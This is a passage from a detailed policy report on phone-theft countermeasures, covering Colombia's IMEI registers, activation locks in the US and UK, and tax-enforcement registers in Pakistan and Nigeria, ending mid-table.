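The early scheme blocked phones that were stolen, lost or unregistered. It had no systematic way to catch stolen phones whose IMEIs had been changed, and in 2015 CRC wrote rules for finding altered IMEIs on the networks. *Control of Mobile Devices with Irregular IMEI in Colombia*, CRC's 2021 account of the system for an ITU panel, lists the five faults that operators looked for under these rules. The last column of the table below gives Asomóvil's count of blocks for 2017.

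| Fault | What the check finds | Blocks in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | The IMEI has the wrong number of digits, or contains letters | No separate figure |
| Invalid | The GSMA never issued the TAC, or it does not fit the phone's behaviour | 1,376,053 |
| Not approved | The TAC belongs to a model that CRC has not approved for use in Colombia | 1,899,425 |
| Duplicated | Two or more phones report the same IMEI | 830,974 |
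| Not registered | The IMEI is missing from the permitted list | 2,394,586 |

Operators checked for invalid IMEIs by comparing them with the GSMA's list. They could also compare the model identified by the TAC with the services, technology and frequency bands the phone actually used. If a phone reports the code of an old 2G-only handset but connects over 4G, somebody has changed its IMEI. This method misses forgers who choose the code of a model with matching capabilities.

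CRC approves phone models to make sure that they meet technical conditions for use in the country, so the rule on unapproved models had little to do with theft. A phone bought legally abroad might never have gone through approval, which Castañeda calls one of the most expensive and complicated procedures that phone users faced.

In 2016 CRC declared an amnesty during which people who had already bought a phone with an altered IMEI were to add it to the permitted list. CRC then ran a publicity campaign urging owners to register before blocking began on 1 May 2017. The amnesty spared many buyers who may not have known their phones were altered, but it also put numbers on the permitted list that CRC had reason to think were false.

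### Finding duplicates in call records

A duplicated IMEI passes every check on the number itself, because the number is genuine. Operators can detect it only from how phones behave. A draft rule that CRC published in 2016 set out three stages: a preliminary diagnosis of the phones on the networks, daily analysis of every active phone, and blocking.

The analysis uses the records that operators keep of each call and data session, mainly for billing. According to Fundación Karisma, CRC required operators to analyse the caller's and recipient's numbers, the location, the time and duration, the IMEI and the SIM's identity. Operators group these records by IMEI. An IMEI that appears with only one SIM raises no suspicion. Even if it appears with several, the most likely explanation is harmless, since people change SIMs when they switch operators, travel, or pass a phone on to a relative.

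Times and places help to separate these people from users of copied IMEIs, because a phone cannot be in calls in two cities at once or cross the country in a few minutes. Suppose three SIMs appear with the same IMEI on one morning.

| SIM | Place | Call begins | Call ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bogotá | 9:00 | 9:12 |
| B | Medellín | 9:08 | 9:15 |
| C | Bogotá | 9:40 | 9:45 |

SIMs A and C could have been in the same phone, because its owner had 28 minutes to swap them. SIM B must have been in a different phone from A, because their calls overlapped by four minutes and B's was made in Medellín, about 240 kilometres from A's in Bogotá. B and C could not have shared a phone either, because someone would have had to carry it to Bogotá at nearly 580 kilometres an hour between B's call and C's. At least two phones are therefore using the number.

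The records do not show which of them is the original. The Medellín phone may be genuine and the Bogotá phone a copy, or the reverse. A and C may also be in separate phones, and all three phones may be copies of a handset that is unused or working in another country. The permitted list helps somewhat if only one of the users has registered the IMEI, but registration shows who registered first, not whose phone was made with that number. Registration became even weaker evidence after the amnesty.

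The method also misses some copies. If B's owner lived in Bogotá and called only in the evenings, the records would look like ordinary SIM swapping. If A and B belonged to different operators, neither company would see the conflict in its own data. The checks therefore run in two cycles, one within each network and another across all of them.

The central cycle was the contentious one. In a consultation on the 2015 rules, one respondent told CRC that it was too expensive, could produce false alarms and exceeded the regulator's powers. The worry about false alarms was reasonable. In the invented example, a five-minute clock error between two networks could create or remove the overlap, although the distance would still reveal the copy.

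### Proving that a phone is the original

The owner of a genuine phone may learn that its IMEI has been copied only when the operator sends a warning. The owner then has to prove that the phone is genuine by filling in a form and supplying evidence before a deadline. The operator checks the owner's identity against its records and looks for signs that the IMEI is the one the factory installed. In a letter of November 2025, CRC (2025) named the original box as the most common proof, provided that the IMEI printed on it matches the one in the phone. An invoice from an authorised shop or an inspection by the manufacturer or the police can also serve as proof. CRC has left the list open so that operators don't reject unusual but valid evidence.

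These rules favour people who keep their packaging. Someone who bought a genuine phone second-hand, without a box or invoice, may have no evidence to offer. A forger can also fake the label on a box. CRC told the ITU panel that attempts to distinguish the genuine phone from the altered one had a "wide margin of error". Disputes are harder to resolve when the people sharing an IMEI use different operators or live in different countries.

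A duplicated IMEI stays on the blocklist permanently, even if an owner proves that their phone is genuine, but the operator makes an exception for that phone. When the deadline for evidence passes, the operator reports the duplicates to the authorities, who are supposed to establish whether anyone tampered with the phones.

Peru's regulator asked Colombia's regulator, CRC, how many Colombians had contested a block for a duplicate IMEI and how many had won. CRC replied that it had no information, so an honest owner's chances of getting a phone unblocked are unknown. Operators had by then blocked about two million IMEIs as duplicates.

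An owner whose phone was blocked only because it was unregistered can still register it for free, and the operator then has 60 hours to restore service. Owners of phones with an invalid IMEI have no such remedy, because CRC treats an invalid IMEI as proof of tampering.

### What happened to theft

This table combines the figures that CRC and Asomóvil gave Castañeda with those in CRC's reply to Peru. All figures are blocklist entries, in millions.

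| Year | Stolen (CRC) | Stolen (Asomóvil) | Not registered (Asomóvil) | Duplicated (CRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 0.45 | – |
| 2014 | 1.03 | 1.41 | 2.19 | – |
| 2015 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 2.31 | – |
| 2016 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 3.37 | – |
| 2017 | 1.31 | 1.48 | 2.39 | 0.83 |
| 2018 | 1.23 | 1.24 | 1.65 | 0.60 |
| 2019 | 1.24 | – | – | 0.42 |
| 2020 | 0.87 | – | – | 0.07 |
| 2021 | 0.98 | – | – | 0.07 |

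The two theft series disagree, although both come from the central database. Between 2013 and 2014, theft fell according to CRC and rose according to Asomóvil. The following year, it rose according to CRC and fell according to Asomóvil. The counts for the permitted list differ even more: for 2016, CRC reports 4.2 million new IMEIs and Asomóvil reports 43.5 million. CRC also reports the same number of duplicates, 69,892, for 2020 and 2021, which looks like a copying error.

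Neither series shows a lasting fall before 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. Castañeda and the statistician José Alejandro Rozo analysed Asomóvil's monthly figures from January 2013 to April 2019 and found no overall trend. Thefts rose from early 2015 to mid-2017, then levelled off at around 104,000 a month. A rise one month tended to be followed by a fall the next, but the correlation was weak, at about −0.25.

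The registers may still have had an effect. Over the same years Colombians replaced basic handsets with smartphones, which are worth more to a thief, so theft might have risen without the scheme. Testing this would require comparable figures from before 2011, and none exist. The police have recorded complaints since 2003, but in 2017 they received 136,726, while operators blocked almost 1.5 million phones as stolen. The two series are barely correlated, so Castañeda could not use police figures to reconstruct the earlier years.

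From 2014 onwards, operators blocked more phones for being unregistered than for being stolen. In 2017 theft accounted for only 17% of new entries on the blocklist, a smaller share than unapproved models. Some of the other entries were surely stolen phones with new numbers, since a blocked phone that was reprogrammed could appear on the list twice, once as stolen and again as a duplicate. But an unregistered phone may also belong to someone who had not done the paperwork, and the data do not separate these phones from stolen ones.

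The steep fall in duplicates after 2017 is also hard to interpret. Operators may have cleared a backlog of old duplicates, or the checks may have deterred forgers. Forgers may instead have learned to pick numbers that no other phone was using, which no analysis of call records would detect.

### The consultants' verdict and the regulator's

An evaluation that CRC commissioned from a consortium of three consultancies, Econometría, Quantil and Tachyon, was more favourable. CRC's *Resumen ejecutivo del Estudio de Impacto del Marco Regulatorio 2015* (2019) summarises it. The consultants tested whether blocking phones for the new faults had reduced the number blocked for theft. They found a statistically significant reduction after allowing for the exchange rate, the end of minimum-term contracts and the number of IMEIs on the permitted list.

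CRC's count of stolen phones rose in 2016 and 2017, as operators were introducing the new checks. The consultants' result must therefore mean that the count would have risen further without the checks, and the credibility of that claim depends on their model. The result also measures blocked phones rather than thefts, so if victims had become less likely to report a stolen phone, the figures would look the same as if theft had fallen.

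The operators also told the consultants that the scheme had cost them 495 pesos per user in 2012, a peak of 508 pesos (about a quarter of a US dollar) in 2013, and 192 pesos in 2018, for which the data were incomplete. The consultants checked these figures for consistency but did not audit them. They argued that at that price the scheme was almost certainly worth having, even if it reduced theft only slightly.

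That conclusion leaves out the burden on everyone else. In 2017 operators blocked phones about 6.5 million times for reasons other than theft or loss, roughly once for every ten mobile lines in the country. Many of those phones had no doubt been tampered with, but the rest belonged to people who had to find documents, contact their operator, or buy another phone. CRC itself noted that each new control took up more of the public's time, and several operators told it that blocking was driving customers away.

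By April 2019 CRC had conceded, in a discussion paper quoted by Castañeda, that theft figures had not changed significantly. It explained that stolen phones were still being sold in countries that did not apply the blocklists, that they were worth money as parts, and that their IMEIs could be changed.

At the ITU panel in 2021, CRC reported that registering phones to their owners accounted for about 30% of what operators spent on the system, including capital and running costs, and was also the heaviest burden on users. It said new controls had not reduced theft immediately but had produced a slight improvement in the medium term. In the long term, criminals had cancelled out that improvement by becoming quicker at stealing phones, passing them on, altering them and reselling them. CRC concluded that phones would need an IMEI that nobody could alter to make the technical measures more effective.

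The available figures are consistent with that account. By CRC's count, phones blocked as stolen fell from 2.2% of mobile lines in 2013 to 1.9% in 2014 and 2015, then returned to 2.2% in 2016. Five or six annual figures from a disputed database cannot establish the cause, but CRC did not report a success even though it had a strong incentive to do so.

CRC did think the scheme had encouraged people to import and sell phones legally, and that better information had helped the police identify and prosecute offenders. It gave no figures for either benefit.

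### The privacy objection

Karisma objected to the scheme for reasons that would apply even if it had worked. In a 2017 report, it argued that tying every IMEI to a named person ends anonymous communication by phone, and that the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression had rejected such registers for that reason. The 2011 resolution allowed any authority to consult the databases, but Karisma argued that Colombia's constitution allows such access only for a criminal investigation and with a judge's authorisation. Privacy International, a campaign group based in London, published a short version of these arguments with a note that it did not necessarily share Karisma's views.

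Karisma was as worried about the search for duplicates as it was about the owners' details. Call records show whom a person contacts, when, for how long and from where, and together they can reveal habits and relationships as clearly as the content of the calls. Colombia's interception rules protect the content of communications, but CRC had required operators to analyse call records for every active phone, and to give some of them to the regulator, without comparable safeguards.

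Karisma also criticised the private administrator, Informática El Corte Inglés, which answers to the operators under contract. Karisma said that neither CRC nor the ministry had seen that contract. No rule obliged the company to publish statistics, so Castañeda later had to assemble his evaluation from information requests and data that Asomóvil obtained for him.

The report gives two foreign examples of abuse. Mexico abolished a similar register in 2011 after criminals bought its data and used it for extortion and kidnapping. In Ukraine in 2014, people at a protest received a text message telling them they were "registered as a participant in a mass riot." The Mexican case is the closer parallel, because sending the Ukrainian message required only a list of the phones near the protest, which any mobile network can produce. A register like Colombia's would add the name and home address of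 each person on that list.

Karisma proposed instead keeping a blocklist of phones that victims report stolen, sharing it between operators at home and abroad, and pursuing the gangs. It thought this would be equally effective, but nobody has tested that claim, and a blocklist alone would let through any stolen phone whose IMEI had been changed. CRC's findings support part of Karisma's claim, because CRC wrote in 2022 that owner registration had not affected national theft rates in the long run. That removes the main justification for collecting owners' data.

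During the 2011 consultation, six years before Karisma's report, CRC defended its access to the central database as necessary to monitor the effect of its rules. Castañeda found no sign that CRC had used the database to directly measure their effect on theft. When CRC told Peru that Colombia could do without owner registration, it cited the cost to operators, the trouble for users, the large number of blocks and the lack of a lasting effect on theft, but not privacy.

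### What survives

Reform took much longer than CRC had planned. The Cámara de Comercio de Bogotá, the city's chamber of commerce, expected a draft decision on the permitted list in 2019, according to its *Acciones interinstitucionales contra el hurto a celulares*. CRC published its analysis of the options in October 2020 and a proposal in November 2021. In July 2024, a phone user asked how the new procedure for unregistered phones would work, and CRC (2024) replied that the proposal was still under discussion.

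Resolution 7811 of 2025 finally abolished the blocking of unapproved models from 1 October that year. In December, after a surge of complaints, CRC (2025) wrote to Claro, one of the largest operators, about customers who said it was still refusing to register unapproved phones. CRC instructed Claro to register them, and told it that operators must not send customers texts threatening to block such phones.

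The same resolution made more blocks temporary. Operators could already remove a stolen or lost phone from the blocklist after three years, and they can now do the same for invalid and unregistered IMEIs. They check every six months whether a removed number has reappeared on a network, and if it has, they can block it again as a repeat case. This keeps the list from growing indefinitely, but a thief who waits three years may be able to use a stolen phone for a few months.

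The permitted list itself is still in use. Slides that CRC's director presented in March list both registers among the country's current measures against phone crime (Bustamante, 2026). In June, CRC (2026) confirmed that operators must still block any phone missing from the permitted list. The duty to register falls mainly on importers, and individuals have to register only phones that they bring in as travellers or receive by post.

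A police officer asked the CRC, the regulator, whether he should issue a fine, seize the phone, destroy it, or tell the owner how to register when he stopped someone carrying an unregistered phone. Fifteen years after the scheme began, the CRC replied that the question was outside its powers and was up to the police and the courts.

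## 2013 onward: locks tied to the owner's account

In April 2012 American carriers promised to block phones that customers reported stolen and to share their blocklists through the GSMA's database. Two years later the FCC (2014), the US telecoms regulator, noted that police in big cities were reporting that phone theft was rising by 6% to 23% a year. The database had not stopped the rise, though thefts might have climbed even further without it because smartphones were spreading fast.

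Nobody knew how many phones thieves were taking. One consumer survey estimated about three million a year. In 2014, a working group of carriers, manufacturers and police that advised the FCC estimated considerably more than one million, Mobile World Live reported. The group had scaled up figures from 21 police departments serving 20 million people, according to International Business Times, so its estimate left out thefts that victims reported only to their carrier.

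The same group listed the database's weaknesses in the FCC's *Report of Technological Advisory Council (TAC) Subcommittee on Mobile Device Theft Prevention* (2015). Some carriers, especially small ones, neither blocked stolen phones nor shared their numbers. Those that took part exchanged data only once a day. Police officers did not always know what an IMEI was or how to look one up. Changing an IMEI was legal in the United States, and websites openly offered the service. The group's unfinished draft, the FCC's *Evaluation of Theft Prevention Measures* (2016), adds that a blocked phone could still use Wi-Fi to browse, send messages and make calls.

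Politicians therefore began to demand a "kill switch", a way to disable a stolen phone remotely on any network. In 2013 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, and San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, were pressing manufacturers through a coalition called Secure Our Smartphones. Boris Johnson joined them that August, according to the Mayor of London's *Boris Johnson Joins International “Secure Our Smartphones” Initiative* (2013). The campaign had a practical advantage over the blocklist because it needed cooperation from a few manufacturers instead of hundreds of operators.

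### How an activation lock works

Apple released its version, Activation Lock, with the iOS 7 operating system in September 2013. Samsung introduced a similar Reactivation Lock the same year.

When the owner of an iPhone signs in to an Apple account and turns on Find My, the service for locating a lost phone, Apple's servers record that the phone belongs to that account. This switches on the lock automatically. A thief can erase the phone, including the owner's data and passcode, but the ownership record remains on Apple's servers.

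An erased phone has to go through set-up before anyone can use it, and during set-up it identifies itself to Apple's activation server. If the phone is still tied to an account, the server withholds activation until someone enters the owner's credentials. An owner who wants to sell the phone has to remove it from the account first.

Changing the IMEI does not by itself defeat the lock. Apple can recognise a phone by other identifiers, including one fixed in the processor at the factory, so the ownership record stays attached to the hardware. A thief would have to compromise the phone's software to make it skip activation or pass for a different device.

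The lock also relies on a secret the owner knows, whereas a blocklist relies on the number the handset reports. Anyone trying to set up the phone has to prove a right to it, although the mobile network authenticates the phone's identity no better than before.

The check takes place between the phone and its manufacturer over any internet connection, so it still works if the phone is exported to a country where operators don't block stolen phones, or if it is used only on Wi-Fi.

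The FCC working group distinguished this kind of lock, which protects the phone constantly once the owner has turned it on, from remote locking and erasing, which the owner has to trigger after a theft. If the owner doesn't notice the loss for a day, only the first kind protects the phone in the meantime.

Turning on the lock does not put a phone on the blocklist or notify the operator. The working group opposed making manufacturers disclose which phones had the lock enabled, because it considered this private information and feared that disclosure would discourage people from using the lock. A buyer therefore has to check both the blocklist and the lock. On the American lookup service described in CTIA's *FAQs*, a green result means only that nobody has flagged the phone on the Block List, and CTIA warns that an owner's lock may still prevent its use.

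### Laws, defaults and owners

California passed a law covering smartphones manufactured on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in the state. Minnesota passed a shorter one, and manufacturers and carriers made a voluntary commitment through CTIA. The FCC working group compared the three.

| Feature | CTIA commitment | California | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner can make the phone unusable to others | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
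| Lock survives a factory reset | Required where technically feasible | Required | Not mentioned |
| Owner can erase the phone remotely | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Phone prompts the owner to turn on the protection during set-up | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
| Owner can opt out | Not mentioned | Required | Not mentioned |
| No charge to the buyer | Required | Not mentioned | Required |

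California's rule on set-up was probably the most important difference. A thief usually cannot tell from the outside whether a phone is locked, so the deterrent depends on how many owners use the lock. If a third of phones are locked, two thirds of those stolen at random are still usable. FCC chairman Tom Wheeler wanted to go further than a prompt, and in December 2014 he asked five carriers to make locking, wiping and restoring "operational by default" on all devices by the end of March 2015, according to eWeek's *FCC Asks Wireless Carriers to Help Cut Smartphone Thefts by Q1 2015*.

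The FCC draft summarises an April 2016 online poll for CTIA of 1,008 American adults who used a smartphone or tablet. About half of the smartphone owners said their phone had built-in software to lock, locate or erase it remotely, but only about a third of all smartphone owners said they had enabled it. Nearly half of those who had not enabled it were worried about locking the phone or erasing their data by accident. The poll may understate protection, since it asked about remote features and some iPhone owners could have had Activation Lock on without knowing it.

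As locks spread, the industry lost interest in policing the IMEI. Its earlier work had reduced the number of devices with vulnerable IMEIs, by 77% according to the FCC report, although two manufacturers accounted for 83% of the compromised models. The GSMA had paid a company to look for such weaknesses, but ended the service in 2011. When the working group recommended reviving it, only one carrier offered support.

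### Did theft fall?

The best early evidence comes from London. The UK government's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) used police records of phone thefts between August 2012 and 5 January 2014. It compared the number of iPhones stolen each day before and after Apple released iOS 7, alongside the figures for Samsung phones.

Thefts of iPhones rose at first. Apple had put the iPhone 5S and 5C on sale at the same time, and the analysts thought a rise was normal after a launch. Thefts then fell faster than the trend. By the end of the period, thieves were taking 3 to 15 fewer iPhones a day than the trend implied, a difference that was statistically significant at the 95% level. Police intelligence also indicated that some stolen iPhones were selling for less on the black market.

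The early effect was modest. Londoners reported almost 100,000 stolen phones in 2013, or about 270 a day, and iPhones made up just over half of the phones in the study. A reduction of 3 to 15 a day is therefore roughly 2% to 11% of iPhone thefts. But the data end less than four months after the release, before many thieves or buyers would have learned what the lock did.

The analysts also measured which models thieves targeted. They divided a model's share of thefts where the thief could choose, such as snatches, by its share of thefts where choice was unlikely, such as burglaries. If a model made up 22% of snatched phones and 10% of phones taken in burglaries, thieves were targeting it 120% more than chance would predict. The iPhone 5 was the most targeted, followed by the 5C and the 5S, which had both gone on sale with Activation Lock. The lock had therefore not yet made these newer models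 unattractive to thieves.

Samsung phones were an imperfect comparison. Samsung was introducing its own lock, which could have reduced thefts of its phones and hidden part of Apple's effect. Thieves might also have switched from iPhones to Samsungs, which would have made Apple's lock appear to reduce phone theft across the city more than it did. London's police also started Operation Ringtone in February 2013, with extra patrols where thieves were active and checks on second-hand dealers.

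The campaigning politicians published larger numbers, which The Register (2015) reported.

| City | What the coalition counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | All smartphone thefts | January 2013 to December 2014 | −27% |
| San Francisco | iPhone crime | January 2013 to December 2014 | −40% |
| New York | All smartphone thefts | January 2013 to December 2014 | −16% |
| New York | iPhone robberies | January 2013 to December 2014 | −25% |
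| London | All smartphone thefts | October 2013 to October 2014 | −40% |

The coalition credited kill switches, which it had spent two years campaigning for. The London comparison begins a month after Apple released its lock, so it has no earlier baseline. At most, it shows what happened as more people installed iOS 7. The figures for the two American cities start before the release, but a fall between two dates could also reflect better policing, a general decline in street crime, or victims reporting fewer thefts.

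Comparing phones with and without the lock in the same city is more informative, because policing and general crime trends should affect both. *Reducing Mobile Device Theft*, a resolution by the International Association of Chiefs of Police, includes such a comparison for three cities. In New York, thefts of devices with Activation Lock fell by 17% in the first five months of 2014. In the six months after the lock's introduction, they fell by 24% in London, and robberies fell by 38% in San Francisco. Thefts of devices without the lock rose in all three cities.

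A general fall in crime does not easily explain that pattern, which is the strongest reason to think the lock deterred thieves. The pattern also suggests that some thieves took other phones instead. If so, the net benefit was smaller than the fall in iPhone thefts, at least until other manufacturers had locks too. The resolution does not separate displaced thefts from thefts the lock prevented.

American officials hoped for a better test once the 2015 rules took effect. In April 2016 the FCC working group was still waiting for figures from carriers and police, and its draft contains no estimate of the effect on theft.

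Phone theft continued, whatever the locks achieved at first. The GSMA wrote in 2025 that operators using its registry were still reporting about 1% of active subscribers' phones stolen each year, and attributed this to criminals adapting. It cites a 2022 police report of more than 90,000 stolen phones in London, not far below the total for 2013. Londoners owned more smartphones by then, and those phones were worth more, so the risk of theft might have been higher without locks. Nearly every new phone now had a lock, but the London totals alone do not show a clear effect.

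### What a locked phone is still worth

A thief who cannot sell a phone whole can sell its screen, cameras and other parts. The GSMA describes organised groups that divide the work of dismantling phones and finding buyers at home or abroad. They can do this without the owner's password, as long as they know how to take each model apart.

Manufacturers have responded by pairing parts with phones. A component such as a screen or battery can carry an electronic identifier, which the phone reads after a repair. If the component came from a phone that is still locked, the repaired phone can reject it or limit what it does. By 2026 iPhone owners could lock individual components, according to Le Touz and Puga, researchers at the network-security company Infoblox. Pairing reduces the value of parts that contain electronics, but it cannot protect a plain metal frame. It can also obstruct an honest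 repairer whose spare parts came from someone who forgot to turn the lock off.

Recyclers have a similar problem with whole phones, because they receive legitimate handsets whose former owners have forgotten their passwords or cannot be reached. The FCC draft reports that the industry had found some solutions by 2016 but still worried that a way to override the lock would weaken it for everyone. The industry had abandoned Regional Theft Guard for much the same reason.

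An owner's lock also doesn't protect a phone that has never had an honest owner. Thieves steal new phones from warehouses and lorries before anyone has tied them to an account. In response, operating-system providers have taken steps to keep some phones inactive until a shop has sold them. People who use false details to get phones on credit can tie them to their own accounts. The GSMA cites a survey estimating that device fraud cost carriers worldwide more than $10.8 billion in 2021.

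Other thieves get the passcode along with the phone and use it to change the owner's account settings. The GSMA describes such attacks on iPhones as sophisticated but rare. When the phone is away from familiar places, Apple's Stolen Device Protection requires a face or fingerprint scan, rather than the passcode, for sensitive actions. It also delays some critical changes. Google announced a comparable feature, Identity Check, in 2024.

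Tricking the owner takes much less skill. Le Touz and Puga began investigating after a friend's iPhone was stolen in Asia and the family received a message linking to a copy of Apple's Find My page. The page showed the phone moving on a map, then asked for the passcode. The researchers traced it to dozens of Telegram groups, where sellers offered fake pages, message templates and recorded calls that imitated Apple, Samsung and Xiaomi in several languages. They linked more than 10,000 web domains to the trade. Infoblox saw traffic to the fraudulent domains rise by 350% in 2025.

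The trade survives because trying to unlock a phone costs little compared with what an unlocked phone can sell for. An attempt on a recent iPhone cost between $5 and $50, and under $10 on average, while an unlocked high-end phone could sell for hundreds of dollars. If unlocking added $300 to a phone's resale value, a thief paying $10 an attempt would break even with one success in thirty.

The same research contains good evidence that the lock itself had held up. Software could unlock older iPhones automatically, but Le Touz and Puga found no publicly known flaw that gave access to the latest models or to iOS versions above 17.0. Some sellers cheated thieves by charging for secret exploits that did not exist. A locked phone was "almost worthless" on the black market. The tools erased each phone as soon as they got in, which suggests the customers wanted the hardware more than the owner's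 data.

In the 2000s criminals paid for boxes that rewrote the IMEI without the owner's involvement. By 2026 they were paying for help persuading owners to give up a password. Owners could now refuse, but a seller could message thousands of people for very little money.

### Who should hold the switch

The GSMA supported locks but opposed a centrally controlled kill switch. In 2014 it published requirements for anti-theft features, which included a warning that such a switch could put users at greater risk than theft did. The GSMA repeated in its 2025 report that the switch would endanger a country's cyber security "if abused or broken". Anyone who gained control of it could disable huge numbers of working phones at once. Critics later raised the same objection to kill switches in AI chips.

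The alternative was to let owners decide. Under the GSMA requirements, the owner can disable a stolen phone and restore it after getting it back. The 2016 version also covers how to verify that a request to disable a phone is genuine and secure the servers that carry it out. California's law gives the owner the right to turn the protection off altogether, and the CTIA commitment requires that a locked phone still be able to make emergency calls.

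Owner control limits who may properly order a lock, but the system still depends on the manufacturer's servers. An attacker who took over an activation server might be able to lock out many owners or release many stolen phones. This dependence is less dangerous than a switch designed for mass use, because a phone that is already set up does not need to be reactivated every day. Owners must still trust the manufacturer's security and its willingness to resist improper demands.

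Some companies that finance phones use the same technology to lock a handset when the customer misses a payment, and can unlock it within seconds of receiving the money. These locks, too, can survive a factory reset.

In 2025 the GSMA proposed that manufacturers and operating-system developers use blocklist data to deny service to stolen phones, including those on Wi-Fi or in countries whose operators do not block them. This would help victims who had never turned on a lock, but it would also make owners more dependent on a shared list they do not control. A mistaken entry could make a phone unusable everywhere, not only on mobile networks.

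## 2018 onward: registers that enforce import duty and device approval

On 1 December 2018 Pakistan launched a register used to deny mobile service to phones whose owners or importers have not paid duty. Nigeria has since opened a system to keep unapproved models off its networks, and Russia has approved the rules for a national database due to start in 2027. Catching thieves is at most a secondary aim of these schemes.

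A blocklist works for stolen phones because victims have good reason to report them. Smugglers won't report their own phones, so a government that wants to stop untaxed phones has to keep a list of permitted phones that have met its conditions and refuse the rest.

Unlike a theft victim, the phone's user may also now oppose blocking, because they paid less for an untaxed phone and want it to keep working. An activation lock doesn't help the tax authority, because the person evading the duty owns the phone and knows the password. The phone may also be genuine and still have its factory IMEI, so the network has no false number to detect.

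### Pakistan's DIRBS

The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA), the country's telecoms regulator, runs the Device Identification, Registration and Blocking System (DIRBS) with the tax authority, the Federal Board of Revenue. *DIRBS SOP* (2019), the PTA's procedures manual, traces the scheme to a 2015 telecoms policy on stolen phones and phones with duplicate or non-standard identifiers, the usual targets of an anti-theft register. The tax authority's involvement made DIRBS a means of collecting duty as well.

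People who bring phones into Pakistan can each register up to five per calendar year, through an operator's service centre or franchise, among other channels. DIRBS generates a payment slip with its own reference number, and the owner pays the duty through a bank, according to the State Bank of Pakistan's circular to banks, *Implementation of Device Identification Registration & Blocking System (DIRBS)* (2023). Samaa TV's *PTA upgrades system against unregistered mobile use* reports that the networks block a phone if its owner has not registered it and paid within 60 days.

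The August 2023 bank circular concerns Azad Jammu and Kashmir and Gilgit-Baltistan, two territories the scheme reached almost five years after its launch. Until then, an untaxed phone could presumably keep working there.

The 60 days give travellers time to pay, but they also let a dishonest seller disappear before the phone is blocked. *DIRBS is a bust but there may be a way out yet* (2020), an article in the Pakistani business magazine Profit, gives the example of an iPhone sent as a gift by a brother in Dubai. It works with a local SIM for up to two months, and then the network cuts it off. Other people thought they had bought legitimate phones and learned that the phones were smuggled only when they stopped working.

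Pakistanis living abroad and foreign visitors complained repeatedly about losing service during short trips. A visitor's phone with a Pakistani SIM looks the same on the network as an untaxed import. The authorities responded by softening the scheme. The Federal Board of Revenue's *Latest FBR Releases* announces temporary registration, limited to one handset per person, for visitors who do not intend to leave their phone in the country. The Board and the PTA built the registration system with the Federal Investigation Agency, which handles immigration, presumably to check whether the visitor had left. Colombia went further in October 2025, when it stopped blocking unapproved models.

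### Imports and revenue

The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) offers growth in legal imports as its main evidence of success. Its *DIRBS Creating Opportunities & Aiding Economic Growth of Pakistan* (2020) reports that legal imports rose 63%, from 17.2 million devices in 2018 to 28.02 million in 2019. The 2020 total had reached 32.83 million by 9 December.

Demand for phones seldom grows that fast in a single year, so much of the increase probably came from traders who had previously smuggled their stock. But smartphones made up little of the increase. vLex's *DIRBS helps stop use of illegally imported mobile devices* (2019), a news report based on PTA figures, gives 7.64 million smartphone imports for the first eleven months of 2019, against 7.24 million in all of 2018. If December was an average month, the 2019 total was about 8.3 million. That is a rise of 15%, but it accounts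 for only about a tenth of the 10.8 million extra devices. The rest must have been mostly basic phones and other connected equipment, on which a smuggler has less to gain per item.

Import figures also leave out phones assembled in Pakistan. The PTA credits DIRBS with the opening of 29 local assembly plants, which had made more than 20 million devices since 2019. A trader who switched from smuggling to selling locally assembled phones would not increase legal imports, but the government would probably still count that as a success.

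The Pakistani news site ProPakistani, citing official documents, reports that the tax authority collected 122 billion rupees on commercial imports between 2018 and 2021. Without revenue figures for earlier years, it is impossible to tell how much of that DIRBS added, and the system was running for only the last month of 2018. The 35 billion rupees that individuals paid between 2019 and 2021 are a clearer gain, because the government had collected nothing in that category before.

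By December 2020 the PTA had also blocked large numbers of phones.

| What the PTA blocked by December 2020 | Number | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or replica devices | 24.3 million | 96.7% |
| Cloned or duplicated IMEIs | 657,645 | 2.6% |
| IMEIs reported stolen | 175,000 | 0.7% |

Stolen phones hardly register in these totals. In Colombia, which started from theft, they still made up 17% of new blocks in 2017.

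Later counts are harder to believe. Ahmed reports in the Gulf News article *Pakistan* that the PTA blocked nearly 100 million devices in the 2024–25 fiscal year alone, about four times as many as in the first two years combined. The number may be a running total, or it may count IMEIs, so that a phone with two SIM slots appears twice.

### What a copied number is worth

The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) compares IMEIs with the GSMA's database to find counterfeits, according to its slides (2023). This catches invented model codes, but a phone with an IMEI copied from a registered handset passes, and its owner avoids the duty.

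Whether copying an IMEI is worthwhile depends largely on the cost of registering a phone honestly. *IMEI Under Control* (2026), a Russian news report from www1.ru, puts that cost at 500 to 700 rubles per smartphone in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, and at 54,258 lira (92,238 rubles) in Turkey.

Suppose a repair shop charges 5,000 rubles to copy a registered number onto a phone, and the network soon detects half of the copies. The owner would need two attempts on average and pay 10,000 rubles in total. That is about a ninth of the Turkish charge, so a dishonest owner in Turkey would save more than 80,000 rubles. In Kazakhstan, the same service would cost at least fourteen times as much as registering the phone legally, so hardly anyone would want it. Better detection makes cheating more expensive, but owners have no reason to cheat if the duty is low enough.

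Pakistan's 657,645 cloned IMEIs are consistent with this account but do not prove it. The PTA's figure does not separate owners avoiding duty from counterfeiters who copied real numbers to get cheap replicas onto the network. It also counts IMEIs, each of which may have been used on several handsets, and includes only the cloned ones that the PTA detected.

As in Colombia, the honest owner of the original, who has paid the duty, may then have to prove that their phone is genuine.

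### Nigeria's Device Checker

Nigeria puts more of the work on dealers, before a phone reaches a customer. Its Communications Act of 2003 already required approval for telecoms equipment before anyone sold or used it. In August 2024 the regulator, the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC), issued new business rules for approval, and it built the Device Checker system to enforce them. Importers and dealers open an account and upload the IMEIs of their stock before selling it, much as India requires registration before sale. The NCC can then look up who imported a phone and when it arrived. Buyers can dial \*315# to check a phone before they pay.

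On 27 November 2026, NCC officials presented the first results at a briefing in Lagos. Anuforo (2026) reported the figures in the Nigerian newspaper The Sun, in *NCC restricts 1.58m fake, cloned IMEIs, blocks 10,721 before registration*.

| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
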